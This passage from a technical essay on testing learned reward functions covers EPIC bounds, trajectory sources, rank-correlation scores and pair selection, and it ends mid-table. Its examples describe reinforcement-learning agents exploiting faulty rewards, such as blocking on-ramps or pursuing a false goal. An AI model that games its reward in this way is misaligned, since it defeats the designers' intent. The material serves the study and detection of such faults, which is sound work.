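Here ‖R‖ measures the typical size of the true rewards, and K is a factor that grows as coverage gets worse. K must be large enough that two policies, the best one for the candidate reward and the best one for the true reward, never make a transition at any time step with more than K times its probability in the coverage distribution. If one of the policies makes a transition with probability 0.5 at some step and the coverage distribution gives it a probability of 0.001, K must be at least 500.

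If the coverage distribution leaves out a transition that either policy makes, no value of K is large enough, so the theorem gives no bound. This happens with the delivery robot when the sample contains only harmless behaviour.

The bound is tightest when the coverage distribution resembles what the two policies do. But finding these policies requires training, and the designer may not know the environment in which the agent will eventually work. Gleave and colleagues therefore advise broad coverage of plausible transitions. Covering every combination of old state, action and new state equally would also satisfy the theorem, but could make the bound much looser. A 10 × 10 grid with four possible moves has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 such combinations, so K could be as high as 40,000. An agent that moves one square at a time can make at most 400 of these transitions, and covering only those equally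 brings K down to 400 or less.

Even then, the bound is usually too loose to be useful. Suppose every reward is 1 or −1 and γ is 0.99. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so regret can't exceed 200. With K = 400, the bound is 640,000 × D, which is below 200 only if D is less than about 0.0003. The smallest distance for any learned reward function in the paper's PointMaze experiments was 0.026. A large distance doesn't imply high regret either. If actions have no effect on what happens, every policy does equally well and regret is zero for any candidate reward.

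Laidlaw and colleagues prove a related result that uses an average where K uses the worst case. It says how much an agent trained on the candidate must improve on the base policy:

true gain ≥ (candidate gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Each gain is measured in standard deviations of its own reward under the base policy, and r is the correlation between the two rewards under that policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from the base policy. To compute it, we divide the agent's rate of visits to each state-action pair by the base policy's rate, average these ratios over the agent's visits, and subtract 1.

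Suppose r is 0.9 and training raises the candidate reward by 0.8 standard deviations. If the agent concentrates on half of the base policy's behaviour, it visits those states and actions twice as often, so χ² is 1 and the true reward rises by at least 0.40 standard deviations. If it concentrates on 1% of that behaviour, it visits them 100 times as often, so χ² is 99 and the true reward could fall by as much as 3.9 standard deviations, even though r and the candidate gain are the same. As with K, there is no guarantee if the agent does something that the base policy never does.

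Neither theorem applies to TAC, which uses only the order of returns. A high TAC gives no comparable limit on regret, as the delivery robot's score of 0.997 shows.

### Random, expert and mixed samples

In 2020, Gleave and colleagues tested the effect of coverage in PointMaze with transitions from a policy that moves at random, an expert that goes to the goal, and a mixture that has a 5% chance of switching between the two at each step. They also tried deliberately bad sources, including a "jail" in which a random policy can't leave a small square away from the goal, and a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal.

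"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" compares four learned reward functions with the true one. One came from regression on the true rewards, one from preferences between trajectories and two from AIRL. The paper adds a fifth, Mirage, designed to defeat the test. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The table gives each reward function's EPIC distance from the true reward for each source, and the true return of agents trained on it.

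| Reward function | Random | Expert | Mixture | Jail | Wrong corner | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.705 | 0.206 | −5.5 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | 0.463 | 0.349 | −5.6 |
| AIRL (states only) | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | 0.713 | 0.710 | −27.3 |
| AIRL (states and actions) | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.558 | 0.669 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | 0.00003 | 0.00005 | −30.4 |

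The four learned reward functions rank in the same order on the random, expert and mixed samples, and their returns after training follow that order too. Mirage looks better than any of them on the random sample and almost perfect on the expert one, but agents trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the worse AIRL reward. The expert gains nothing by going near the false goal, and the random policy rarely gets that far. Only the mixture exposed the fault, because it often gets around the wall and then strays. Even on the mixed sample, Mirage ranked level with the states-only AIRL reward, although it led to a somewhat lower return.

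In the jail, the order of the learned reward functions changes. The AIRL reward that uses states and actions comes out closer to the truth than the regression reward, although it produced far worse agents. Gleave and colleagues report that EPIC's order changed under only one of their four bad sources, but their figures show that the two AIRL rewards also swap places in the wrong-corner sample. The remaining two sources draw the old and new states independently, which produces many impossible jumps. They leave the learned reward functions in the usual order, but Mirage again looks better than all of them.

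The results for the return-based distance from the paper's shaping experiment are more relevant to someone using TAC. This distance was more sensitive than EPIC to the choice of sample. On random trajectories, the states-only AIRL reward was 22 times as far from the truth as the preference reward, but on expert trajectories it was only about 1.5 times as far. In the jail, the regression reward ranked last of the four learned functions, with a distance of 0.810, even though it produced near-expert agents.

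Even with 131,072 trajectories per sample, this measure put Mirage less than 0.00001 away from the true reward on the expert's trajectories. More trajectories from the same expert would hardly have helped, because almost none would have gone near the false goal. Mirage is an artificial case, but the on-ramp example also has a fault in situations that ordinary behaviour doesn't reach.

### Impossible and missing transitions

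Later work found problems with both very broad and very sparse coverage. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that EPIC removes shaping by combining states at random, which can produce impossible transitions, such as a home robot appearing to teleport across a room. A learned reward function was not trained on such transitions, so the rewards it gives them are likely to be arbitrary.

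In one simulation, an agent must reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. One of the reward functions tested was equivalent to the true reward on possible transitions and returned random noise on impossible ones. Agents trained on it did at least as well as those trained on the true reward, with a mean return of 12.2 compared with 9.6. EPIC nevertheless gave it a distance of 0.642 from the true reward on transitions from a random policy.

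An alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to choose next states that could realistically follow. It gave this reward function a distance of 0. EPIC and DARD also ranked learned reward functions differently in a second task, with a simulated robot arm. Agents trained on a regression reward achieved a mean return of 82.3, against 32.8 for agents trained on a preference reward. On transitions from a random policy, EPIC incorrectly placed the preference reward closer to the true reward (0.165, against 0.182 for the regression reward), while DARD correctly placed the regression reward closer (0.050 against 0.064).

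DARD depends on an accurate model and on the environment working the same way when the agent is deployed. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it is a poor choice when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, because it then becomes sensitive to noise. TAC avoids impossible transitions as long as the evaluation set consists of real recordings. But if the rules of the environment later change, previously impossible transitions may become possible, and the recordings provide no evidence about them.

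Missing transitions cause a different error, in which equivalent reward functions can appear different. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show that EPIC can't remove shaping properly when the sample lacks some of the transitions it needs. Their example has eight states, one action and a reward of 1 for every transition before shaping. They added shaping with random potentials 1,000 times and each time calculated EPIC's adjusted reward for one transition, which should always have been the same. Its standard deviation was 0 when the sample included every transition, but rose to 2.84 when about a third were missing and to 7.36 when about 77% were missing.

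Their own measure, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds four terms to the adjustment and relies more on transitions that the sample is likely to contain. They tested it in seven domains, including gridworlds, the strategy game StarCraft II and a hospital dataset. With sparse data, it was better than EPIC and DARD at matching reward functions from the same agent and separating those from different agents.

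SRRD reduces the error from shaping, but it can't supply rewards for transitions missing from the data. If an expert's recorded trajectories never reach Mirage's false goal, Mirage's rewards on the sample are identical to the true ones, and SRRD would also give a distance of 0.

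## Where the trajectories come from

Testers rarely have recordings of the behaviour that training on the candidate reward would produce, so they have to choose a source of trajectories, and each source has gaps.

| Source | What it reaches | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | Blunders and states near the start | Anything that takes skill |
| Expert policy | The best known behaviour | Mistakes and their consequences |
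| Human demonstrations | What people do in practice | Dangerous failures, and tricks that no person would try |
| Behavioural cloning (a policy trained to copy recorded actions) | The recorded behaviour and small slips from it | Anything far from the recordings |
| Scripted agents | What the programmer planned | Anything unplanned |
| Checkpoints (copies of one agent saved during training) | Many levels of skill at one task | Skilled pursuit of a wrong goal |
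| Planner with randomised settings | Many levels of skill, without training a policy | Skilled pursuit of a wrong goal |
| Policies built to improve step by step | A path from poor to expert behaviour | Behaviour off that path |
| Style-conditioned agent (one that can drive, say, timidly or aggressively on request) | Each style it has learned | Other styles |
| Agents trained on different rewards | Skilled pursuit of several goals | Tricks that pay only under other rewards |
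| Imagined trajectories | Any combination of the listed features | Features that nobody listed |

Trajectories can differ in the agent's goal and in how skilfully the agent pursues it. Many of these sources vary only the skill, which is a problem because a faulty reward function gives the agent a different goal.

### Random, expert and recorded behaviour

A random policy needs no training, but it tends to stay close to its start. On an open grid, an agent that moves at random is typically about √t squares from its start after t steps, so 100 steps take it about 10 squares, while an expert walking in a straight line covers 100. Random trajectories therefore test the rewards near the start and provide little evidence about the rest. Expert trajectories reach further but keep to a narrow route.

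Pooling separate recordings of an expert policy and a random policy does not add the states that neither policy usually reaches. In the maze experiment of Gleave and colleagues, the mixed sample exposed the flaw in the Mirage reward because a single policy switched between expert and random behaviour within an episode. The two policies, recorded separately, would seldom have reached the false goal.

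Muslimani and colleagues suggest human demonstrations and behavioural cloning as other sources of trajectories. People try to do a task well, so their demonstrations contain few disasters, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that collecting bad behaviour in the real world can be too dangerous. A cloned policy adds its own mistakes. A small error takes it to a state the demonstrator never visited, where it has no example to copy, so it makes more errors. These mistakes are accidental, so they are unlikely to resemble what an agent learns when a faulty reward function rewards bad behaviour.

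Scripted agents have a similar limitation. The 56 solo drives in the 2026 study by Muslimani and colleagues came from the racing game's built-in drivers, which are programmed to get round the track, so their laps are a poor source of failures. Agents trained by reinforcement learning do produce some failures. The researchers tested such agents with all 552 cars and a limit of 1,800 seconds. Agents trained on the default reward left an average of 5 laps unfinished. The average was 11 for agents trained on a reward function learned from the built-in drivers' laps by a standard method.

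### The Hungry-Thirsty trajectories

Checkpoints are a convenient way to get both good and bad behaviour, because an agent in training passes through many levels of skill. Muslimani and colleagues used partly trained agents to produce the 12 trajectories for their Hungry-Thirsty study. Their appendix describes the procedure, which used one fixed layout:

1. They partly trained agents with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run return of each action in each state. The reward was the study's evaluation metric, the number of steps without hunger.
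2. They switched off exploration, the random actions an agent takes in order to learn, and recorded the agents' behaviour.
3. They sorted the trajectories into three bands by true return: low (from 1 to below 30), medium (from 30 to below 60) and high (60 or more). The best policy averages about 96.3.
4. They drew four trajectories at random from each band.

The main text and the appendix disagree about the source of the trajectories. According to the main text, they came from agents "partially trained with different reward functions", which is also what the paper recommends to others. According to the appendix, the agents trained on the evaluation metric. The appendix is more detailed, so it is probably more accurate. If so, the paper did not test its own recommendation, and the agreement between 12 and 1,200 trajectories is evidence only about sets in which every agent pursued the right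 goal.

A smaller discrepancy is that the list of returns has only 11 values for 12 trajectories: 1, 6, 9, 29, 43, 56, 56, 66, 68, 74 and 90. Four are low, three are medium and four are high, so the missing return should be between 30 and 60.

The training reward matters because trajectories with the same true return can be very different. The study asked participants to choose between pairs of reward functions, and five of these functions rewarded the agent for being hungry but not thirsty. Agents trained on those five ended with mean true returns between 1.1 and 1.6, while the mean for every other function in the study was above 29. These agents probably learned to stay near the water and drink. Their trajectories would mostly belong in the low band, along with those of a beginner that wanders without finding food or water.

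One of the five functions gives a reward of −5 when the agent is both hungry and thirsty, 1.5 when it is only hungry, 3.25 when it is only thirsty and 5 when it is neither. Suppose this function is the candidate, returns are undiscounted, and the agent's time in three 200-step trajectories is divided as follows:

| Trajectory | Steps in neither state | Steps only hungry | Steps both hungry and thirsty | True return | Candidate return |
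|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanders | 1 | 9 | 190 | 1 | −931.5 |
| Stays at the water | 1 | 180 | 19 | 1 | 180 |
| Sometimes eats | 43 | 57 | 100 | 43 | −199.5 |

The candidate correctly ranks the eater above the wanderer, but it ranks the agent at the water above the eater. Its score therefore depends on which kind of failure makes up the low band. A partly trained agent might stay at the water by chance, since every trajectory in this layout starts there, but the procedure doesn't ensure it. Rewarding some agents in training for being hungry but not thirsty would make such trajectories much more likely.

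### Planners and policies of known order

A planner can produce trajectories at different skill levels without a trained policy. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) used one to create 200 evaluation trajectories for each of three simulated flying tasks: joining another aircraft in formation, chasing one, and approaching a runway. The planner uses a learned model that predicts the next state. It samples sequences of actions, keeps the quarter with the highest predicted returns, samples new sequences close to those, and repeats. The aircraft then carries out the first action of the plan, and the planner starts again from the new state.

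For each episode, the researchers randomly chose between 1 and 50 rounds of planning and between 4 and 50 sequences per round. The resulting behaviour ranged from barely better than random with little planning to nearly optimal with a lot. However, the planner always optimised the true reward, so the bad trajectories are failed attempts at the right task.

Neither procedure removes the need for a reference ranking. Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, avoid ranking by hand by building a series of policies whose order is known in advance. They start with pairs of trajectories in which one is better than the other. Behavioural cloning on the worse trajectories gives the first policy. From the better ones, which they assume come from an optimal expert, they estimate how valuable each action is if the expert takes over afterwards. Each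 update then makes valuable actions more likely:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(advantage / α)

The advantage is an action's value minus the average value of the current policy's actions in that state, and α controls the size of the update. Suppose two actions have values 3 and 1 and the policy chooses each half the time. The average is 2, so the advantages are 1 and −1. With α = 1, the probabilities become 88% and 12% after one update and 98% and 2% after two.

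If the calculations are exact, every update raises the policy's true value until it matches the expert's. The researchers choose policies spaced roughly evenly along this sequence of updates and calculate each one's average return under the candidate reward. The score, called the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), is the rank correlation between the policies' order in the sequence and their order by average return.

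They compared three ways to produce the series. One added increasing amounts of noise to a clone of the expert. Another used checkpoints from adversarial imitation learning, which trains an agent until a classifier can't tell its behaviour from the expert's. The third was their own step-by-step method. In DoorKey, the agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. In HalfCheetah, a simulated robot learns to run. The faulty rewards added a small or large bonus for an irrelevant second aim, such as reaching a particular square or keeping the robot's body at a certain height.

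| Task and reward | Noisy clones | Imitation checkpoints | Step-by-step policies | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, true reward | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey, small bonus | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey, large bonus | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah, true reward | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah, small bonus | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah, large bonus | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

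In DoorKey, the slightly faulty reward scored higher than the true one when the noisy clones were used, and in HalfCheetah the two couldn't be separated using the imitation checkpoints. Only the step-by-step policies clearly separated all three rewards in both tasks. Wang and colleagues say the noisy clones failed because very noisy policies all behave almost at random, so adding noise doesn't reliably make them worse.

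They also conclude from TAC's perfect scores that comparing pairs is too coarse, but their comparison changed the trajectories as well as the measure. TAC's trajectories came from only two policies, an expert and a half-trained agent, so a reward function needed only to prefer the expert to get a perfect score. The other columns use 5 policies in DoorKey and 20 in HalfCheetah. Calculating TAC on those same policies would have shown how much of the difference came from the measure.

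The known order depends on a good estimate of the expert's values, which is hard to get from few recordings. The researchers also acknowledge that a high score is evidence for a reward function only within what their starting trajectories cover. If none of the policies between the half-trained agent and the expert reaches a bonus, PPAC can't detect it.

### A test set of 500 trajectories

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used checkpoints on a larger scale. They took their 500 test trajectories from checkpoints saved while training a policy on the true reward. They say they used these trajectories only for evaluation, but an appendix describes a second use.

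The researchers' method, Experience-free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), learns a reward function from preferences between imagined trajectories. Each imagined trajectory is a list of totals, such as the total severity of the restrictions over an episode. The true reward function can't score such a list because it needs data from individual steps. The researchers therefore fitted a substitute function that takes the totals and reproduces the true ranking of the 500 test trajectories as closely as possible. They used this substitute to label the imagined pairs from which EARS learned, then evaluated the learned reward function on the same 500 trajectories.

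EARS thus had indirect information about how to rank its own test set, while the main reward functions it was compared with in that experiment, which a language model wrote from a description, had none. The effect may be small, because the stand-in is meant to represent the true reward everywhere, but the paper's results can't rule out a larger one. Fitting the stand-in on separate trajectories would have avoided the problem. A second set of experiments avoids it by having a language model label the pairs from a written description of the task.

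Whether the 500 trajectories contain behaviour that exploits a wrong reward depends on how much skill the exploit requires. The researchers defined two true rewards for each task, and in the pandemic task the second is the same as the first but without a penalty for tightening restrictions while infections are low. If 0.1% of the population is infected, sick or dead, tightening by one level lowers the first reward by 10 × ((0.001 − 0.005)/0.005)² = 6.4. Doing this three times lowers it by 19.2, as much as keeping the strictest restrictions for all 192 steps of an episode. An untrained policy that changes the restrictions at random will often make this mistake, so early checkpoints probably contain enough of it to expose a candidate reward that leaves out the penalty.

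In the traffic simulation of Laidlaw and colleagues, the exploit is to block the on-ramps. This takes more skill, because the automated cars have to keep it up for a long time. Early checkpoints from training on the true reward are unlikely to block the ramps by chance, and later ones won't learn to if the true reward penalises it. A reward function that leads to blocked ramps could therefore score well on a set of trajectories from these checkpoints.

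In the insulin task, the researchers could have added such behaviour to the test set for the first reward by including trajectories from an agent trained on the second. The second reward penalises insulin use, low blood sugar and death, but not high blood sugar. The agent would therefore have a reason to use less insulin and let blood sugar rise, which the first reward penalises. Its trajectories would show whether a candidate reward function rewards the same behaviour.

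### Agents with different goals

The delivery robot from the previous section shows why it helps to train agents on different rewards. Suppose one agent trains on the number of deliveries, a second on keeping away from people and a third on saving battery power. The first rushes through crowds, the second takes long detours and the third hardly leaves the depot. A person who ranks the three agents' trajectories has to weigh deliveries against danger, so a candidate reward function that counts only deliveries will rank the first agent higher than the person does.

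The most informative member of the mixture is the agent trained on the candidate, because its trajectories contain the behaviour the candidate encourages. If the agent finds an exploit in the candidate, the candidate ranks the resulting trajectories first and the person ranks them last. Suppose a set of 12 trajectories includes some of these, and the two rankings agree on all other pairs. One such trajectory creates 11 discordant pairs out of 66 and lowers the score to 0.67. With two, the score is 0.39, and with four it is 0.03.

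A reward function's score depends on the share of trajectories that come from each agent, which the tester chooses. This can make a comparison between candidates unfair. If the set includes trajectories from an agent trained on candidate A but none from an agent trained on candidate B, it may expose A's exploit and leave B's hidden. The set should include the same number of trajectories from agents trained on each candidate, and every candidate should be scored on the whole set.

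Muslimani and colleagues (2026) trained agents on different rewards in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. The expert judged 148 pairs of clips. Some pairs showed two good landings, and the expert preferred the more efficient one. Others showed two failures, and the expert preferred a quick crash to hovering and wasting fuel before an inevitable crash.

This variety wasn't always enough. Two of the new reward functions that participants in the study designed scored 0.68 and 0.61, although the agents trained on them never landed on the pad in 125 test flights. The clips came from agents trained on other rewards, so the set could be missing any new behavior that agents learned from these two.

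A style-conditioned agent can produce several kinds of behaviour without separate training for each. The same researchers used one to record aggressive and timid races. They began with 81 races and discarded two that the agent failed to finish, to keep data quality high. Such failures are worth keeping when testing a reward function, because a faulty one may rank them too high.

### How well a mixture covers its members

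We can calculate how thoroughly a mixture covers each policy in it. Suppose a tester picks a policy at random before each episode and follows it to the end. Policy A has weight w, meaning that the tester picks it with probability w, and all policies share the same start-state distribution. At any time step t, the probability that the mixture takes action a in state s is at least w times the probability that A does:

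P_mix(s, a at step t) ≥ w × P_A(s, a at step t)

This holds because the mixture follows A with probability w, and the other policies can only add to the total. To get the share of time spent on each state and action, we multiply both sides by (1 − γ)γᵗ, which gives later steps less weight, and add up all the steps. Writing ρ for this time-averaged share, we get

ρ_mix(s, a) ≥ w × ρ_A(s, a), so ρ_A(s, a) / ρ_mix(s, a) ≤ 1/w

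If policy A has a weight of 0.25 in the mixture, the share of time it spends on any state-action pair is at most four times the mixture's share. The ratio reaches 4 only for pairs that no other policy in the mixture visits. The same limit applies to transitions, because the environment's response to an action doesn't depend on which policy chose it.

The result by Laidlaw and colleagues in the previous section uses this kind of time average. If the mixture is the base policy, the ratio is at most 1/w everywhere, so χ² is at most 1/w − 1, which is 3 when w is 0.25. With a correlation of 0.9 and a candidate gain of 0.8 standard deviations, the true reward then rises by at least 0.05 standard deviations. When w is 0.1, χ² could be as high as 9, and the same formula would allow the true reward to fall by up to 0.56 standard deviations.

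The EPIC bound has a stricter condition, which must hold at every time step. Suppose A always goes through a certain door at step 50 of a 100-step episode, and no other policy uses the door. Counting all steps equally, A spends 1% of its time on that transition and the mixture spends 0.25%, which gives a ratio of 4. But at step 50, A makes the transition with probability 1, so the constant K in the bound would have to be at least 1/0.0025 = 400. In general, K could be as large as the number of steps divided by w.

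These results describe the mixture's probabilities, and a small sample may not reflect them. If A has a weight of 0.1, 12 random draws have a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of including none of its trajectories. Taking a fixed number from each policy avoids this, as drawing four trajectories from each band did in Hungry-Thirsty.

Training an agent on each candidate reward function takes a lot of compute, but designers who work by trial and error can save some of it by keeping trajectories from agents they trained on earlier versions. Partial training also takes less compute, although it may stop before the agent finds an exploit.

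Using a planner can also reduce training. The planner's model predicts what will happen without reference to any reward, so a tester can replace the true reward with the candidate and plan again. Similarly, when Bewley and colleagues learned reward functions, their planner used each updated version in turn. A run of 200 episodes took 25 to 60 minutes. In the formation task, a standard learning algorithm needed about 50,000 episodes and nine hours to perform as well.

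However, their planner looked only 10 steps ahead, so it could miss an exploit whose reward comes later. The model also has to be accurate in the unusual states where exploits may occur. The researchers trained theirs on 100,000 random transitions, and it generalised well, which they attribute to the particular dynamics of their flight simulator.

### Imagined trajectories

When running any policy is too expensive or dangerous, a tester can describe outcomes instead. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method, language models propose a small set of features and a plausible range for each. A feature that lies between 0 and 1 at every step, for example, has a total between 0 and 192 over a 192-step pandemic episode. The method draws each feature's total at random from its range, and the two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features. One question might be whether fewer critical cases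 under long, strict restrictions are better than more critical cases under looser ones.

This source can include disasters that nobody would want to record. It can also produce impossible combinations, because it draws each feature separately. For example, if one feature is the severity of restrictions and another is how often they change, it might produce an episode with no restrictions and a hundred changes to them. The researchers report that preferences between impossible trajectories can still help in learning a reward function. They used a language model or a formula to supply the preferences, and they leave open whether people can make sense of such comparisons.

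They used imagined trajectories only for learning and tested the results on real ones. To test a candidate on imagined trajectories, its return must be calculable from the feature totals. This is possible if the candidate multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. It is not possible for the pandemic task's own reward, which raises the restriction level to the power of 1.5. Two steps at level 2 have the same total as one step at level 0 and one at level 4, but the first pair contributes 2 × 2¹·⁵ ≈ 5.7 to the penalty, before scaling, and the second contributes 4¹·⁵ = 8. Most neural networks have the same problem.

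The choice of features also matters. When the researchers drew imagined trajectories from the simulator's raw observations instead of the proposed features, the TAC of the learned reward functions in the insulin task fell from 0.74 to 0.44 for one true reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 for the other. They explain that the raw observations include many irrelevant quantities, so the method used its questions on differences that didn't matter. A feature list can also be too short. If nobody lists danger to people, no imagined trajectory of the delivery robot can show that the candidate ignores it.

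## Which differences between trajectories matter

Trajectories can differ in at least four ways: their returns, the states they visit, the kind of behaviour they show and the features the reward depends on. The advice to choose diverse trajectories is hard to follow because a set can vary widely in one of these ways and hardly at all in another.

### Four kinds of diversity

Suppose the true reward for driving is 1 per kilometre, minus 50 for a crash. A tester collects 12 drives that crash after 5, 10, 15, ..., 60 kilometres, so their true returns run from −45 to 10. The drives may cover many different streets, but they all end in a crash. A candidate reward that leaves out the crash penalty ranks all 66 pairs correctly, so its TAC is 1. A candidate that added 50 for a crash instead of subtracting it would also have a TAC of 1.

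Adding one safe drive of 32 kilometres, which has the highest true return in the set, reveals the flaws in both candidates. The candidate without a penalty ranks this drive below the six longest drives, so that candidate's score falls to (72 − 6)/78, or about 0.85. The candidate that rewards crashes ranks it last and scores 0.69.

Each kind of diversity can leave a gap of this sort:

| The set varies in | Example | What it can't test |
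|---|---|---|
| Return | Drives that all crash, after different distances | Whether crashing is bad |
| States visited | Uneventful drives at the same speed in 12 towns | The reward for speed or safety |
| Kind of behaviour | A safe trip, a parked car and a crash | The size of the crash penalty |
| Reward features | Drives in which higher speed always brings the same loss of comfort | Other trade-offs between speed and comfort |

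The return bands that Muslimani and colleagues used in Hungry-Thirsty guarantee only a spread in return.

Features are the easiest of the four to treat precisely. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, model a person's reward for a trajectory as a weighted sum of its features, w·Φ(τ). Here Φ(τ) lists the feature totals and w lists their weights. Preferring trajectory A to trajectory B then means that

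w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0

The answer depends only on the difference between the two lists of features. If many pairs have differences that point in the same direction, comparing each pair tests the same thing.

For the delivery robot, whose true penalty is 10 deliveries per person endangered, comparing harmless trajectories tests only whether deliveries are good. Two well-chosen pairs can test much more:

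- The person prefers 4 harmless deliveries to 12 deliveries that endanger one person, so the penalty must be above 8.
- The person prefers 15 deliveries that endanger one person to 4 harmless ones, so the penalty must be below 11.

A candidate that gives a reward of 1 per delivery can order both pairs correctly only if its penalty lies between 8 and 11. To choose such pairs, a tester needs a list of the features that matter. A tester without one, as is usual with a neural network, has to rely on varied behaviours and states.

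### Easy and hard pairs

Scores also depend on how difficult the pairs are. Easy pairs compare a success with a collapse, and hard pairs compare two similar trajectories. Suppose candidate A agrees with the person on 99% of easy pairs and 85% of hard pairs, while candidate B agrees on 97% and 60%. Without ties, the score is 2p − 1, where p is the share of pairs on which the candidate agrees with the person.

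| Evaluation set | A's score | B's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All easy | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| 90% easy, 10% hard | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Half easy, half hard | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| All hard | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Both candidate reward functions look nearly perfect on easy pairs, so hard pairs are better for telling them apart, but people also make more mistakes on hard pairs. A common model, which Biyik and colleagues use, gives the probability that a person picks the better trajectory as 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the difference in return. Under this model, the person is right 95% of the time when d is 3 and 73% of the time when d is 1.

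If the person's mistakes are unrelated to the candidate's, an error rate of e multiplies the expected score by 1 − 2e. With 20% errors on the hard pairs, A's expected score falls from 0.70 to 0.42 and B's from 0.20 to 0.12. The gap between them, 0.30, is still more than seven times the gap on easy pairs. But a perfect reward function would score only 0.60 on average, and a tester who didn't know the error rate might reject it.

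Labeling mistakes can even reverse the order of two imperfect candidates. For example, among 50 clear pairs and 50 close ones, one candidate might get 10 close pairs wrong and another might get 6 clear pairs wrong. With perfect labels, they score 0.80 and 0.88. If the person mislabels 30% of the close pairs and none of the clear ones, their expected scores become 0.62 and 0.58. Muslimani and colleagues (2026) prove that label errors don't change which reward function is best under a training objective modelled on TAC, provided that some reward function fits all the correct labels and each label is more likely to be right than wrong. The proof doesn't cover the order of the functions below the best one.

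Reward functions can misrank pairs of trajectories that people find easy to rank. Most people see at once that staying parked is better than driving until a crash, yet most of the published driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined ranked this pair wrongly. Such pairs are the most useful in a test because they separate candidate reward functions and produce few labelling mistakes.

The 148 Lunar Lander pairs in Muslimani and colleagues' 2026 study vary in difficulty because some compare two successes or two failures. The expert judged them from video, without seeing any rewards or measurements. The 11 practitioners' final reward functions scored between 0.24 and 0.81, so the pairs distinguished between them.

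One of these functions gave zero weight to everything except a safe landing. Every failure therefore had a return of 0, so the function couldn't rank two failures, yet it scored 0.73, higher than seven of the other ten. If it put no pair in the wrong order, it ordered about 79 of the 148 pairs correctly and tied the other 69, since √(79/148) is about 0.73. It could score 1 on a set where every pair consisted of a safe landing and a failure. A separate score for each kind of pair would show which kinds a function fails to rank.

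### Choosing pairs by disagreement

When a person can label only a few pairs, it makes sense to ask about those whose answers are hardest to predict. One method trains several reward functions, called an ensemble, on the answers so far and picks the pair on which their predictions vary most. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use an ensemble of ten. The variance of the predictions is 0.16 if five members give trajectory A a 90% chance of being preferred and five give it 10%, but 0 if all ten give it 50%. The method therefore skips pairs for which every member predicts 50%, which are often the pairs that people label least reliably.

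They use a different rule when they assume that the answers contain no mistakes. It considers every set of weights w that fits all the answers so far and finds the smallest and largest difference in return that these weights give a new pair:

ℓ = min w·(Φ₁ − Φ₂) and u = max w·(Φ₁ − Φ₂)

If ℓ is negative and u is positive, some of the remaining reward functions rank the first trajectory higher and others rank the second higher, and the pair's score is u − ℓ. If ℓ and u have the same sign, all the remaining functions rank the pair the same way and the score is 0, however far apart ℓ and u are. The method selects the pair with the highest score for comparison, removes the weights that conflict with the answer, and repeats.

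For the delivery robot, the two earlier answers leave penalties between 8 and 11, if we fix the reward per delivery at 1. The rule would score three new pairs as follows:

| Extra deliveries | Extra people endangered | ℓ | u | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| 19 | 2 | −3 | 3 | 6 |

The rule chooses the last pair. The person would reject 19 extra deliveries that endanger two people, so the penalty must be above 9.5.

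A weakness of this rule is that u − ℓ measures the gap between the most extreme functions, not how evenly the functions split over which trajectory is better. A pair with differences from −0.1 to 100 scores higher than one with differences from −10 to 10, even if nearly all the remaining functions rank the same trajectory higher in the first pair. Biyik and colleagues instead choose the pair whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the weights. If two equally plausible reward functions give trajectory A a 90% and a 10% chance of being preferred, the answer provides 0.53 bits of information on average. If both give it a 50% chance, the answer provides no information.

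A tester often has to fix the evaluation set before any answers arrive. Taking the highest-scoring pairs then produces near-duplicates, because similar pairs have similar scores. Biyik and colleagues point out that choosing only for variety is wasteful too, since it includes questions whose answers are already predictable. Their main method uses a determinantal point process, a way of drawing random sets in which similar items rarely appear together. In a common form, the chance of drawing two particular pairs is proportional to

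q₁²q₂²(1 − s²)

where q₁ and q₂ are how informative the pairs are and s is their similarity. Two pairs with q = 1 and s = 0.9 get a value of 0.19. Two less informative pairs, with q = 0.8 and s = 0.1, get 0.41 and are about twice as likely to form the batch.

These methods choose pairs for learning a reward function, but a tester can adapt them by using the candidates as the ensemble. Calculating returns takes little compute, so the tester can find every pair on which the candidates disagree and ask the person only about those. This won't find faults that all the candidates share. If every candidate leaves out danger to people, they will agree on the pairs that would expose the fault, and the person will never see those pairs.

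### The bias in a chosen set

A set chosen for disagreement shows which of two candidates is better, but it exaggerates the gap between them. Suppose a tester has 1,000 pairs without ties, and candidates A and B order 900 of them the same way.

| Pairs | Number | A correct | B correct | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
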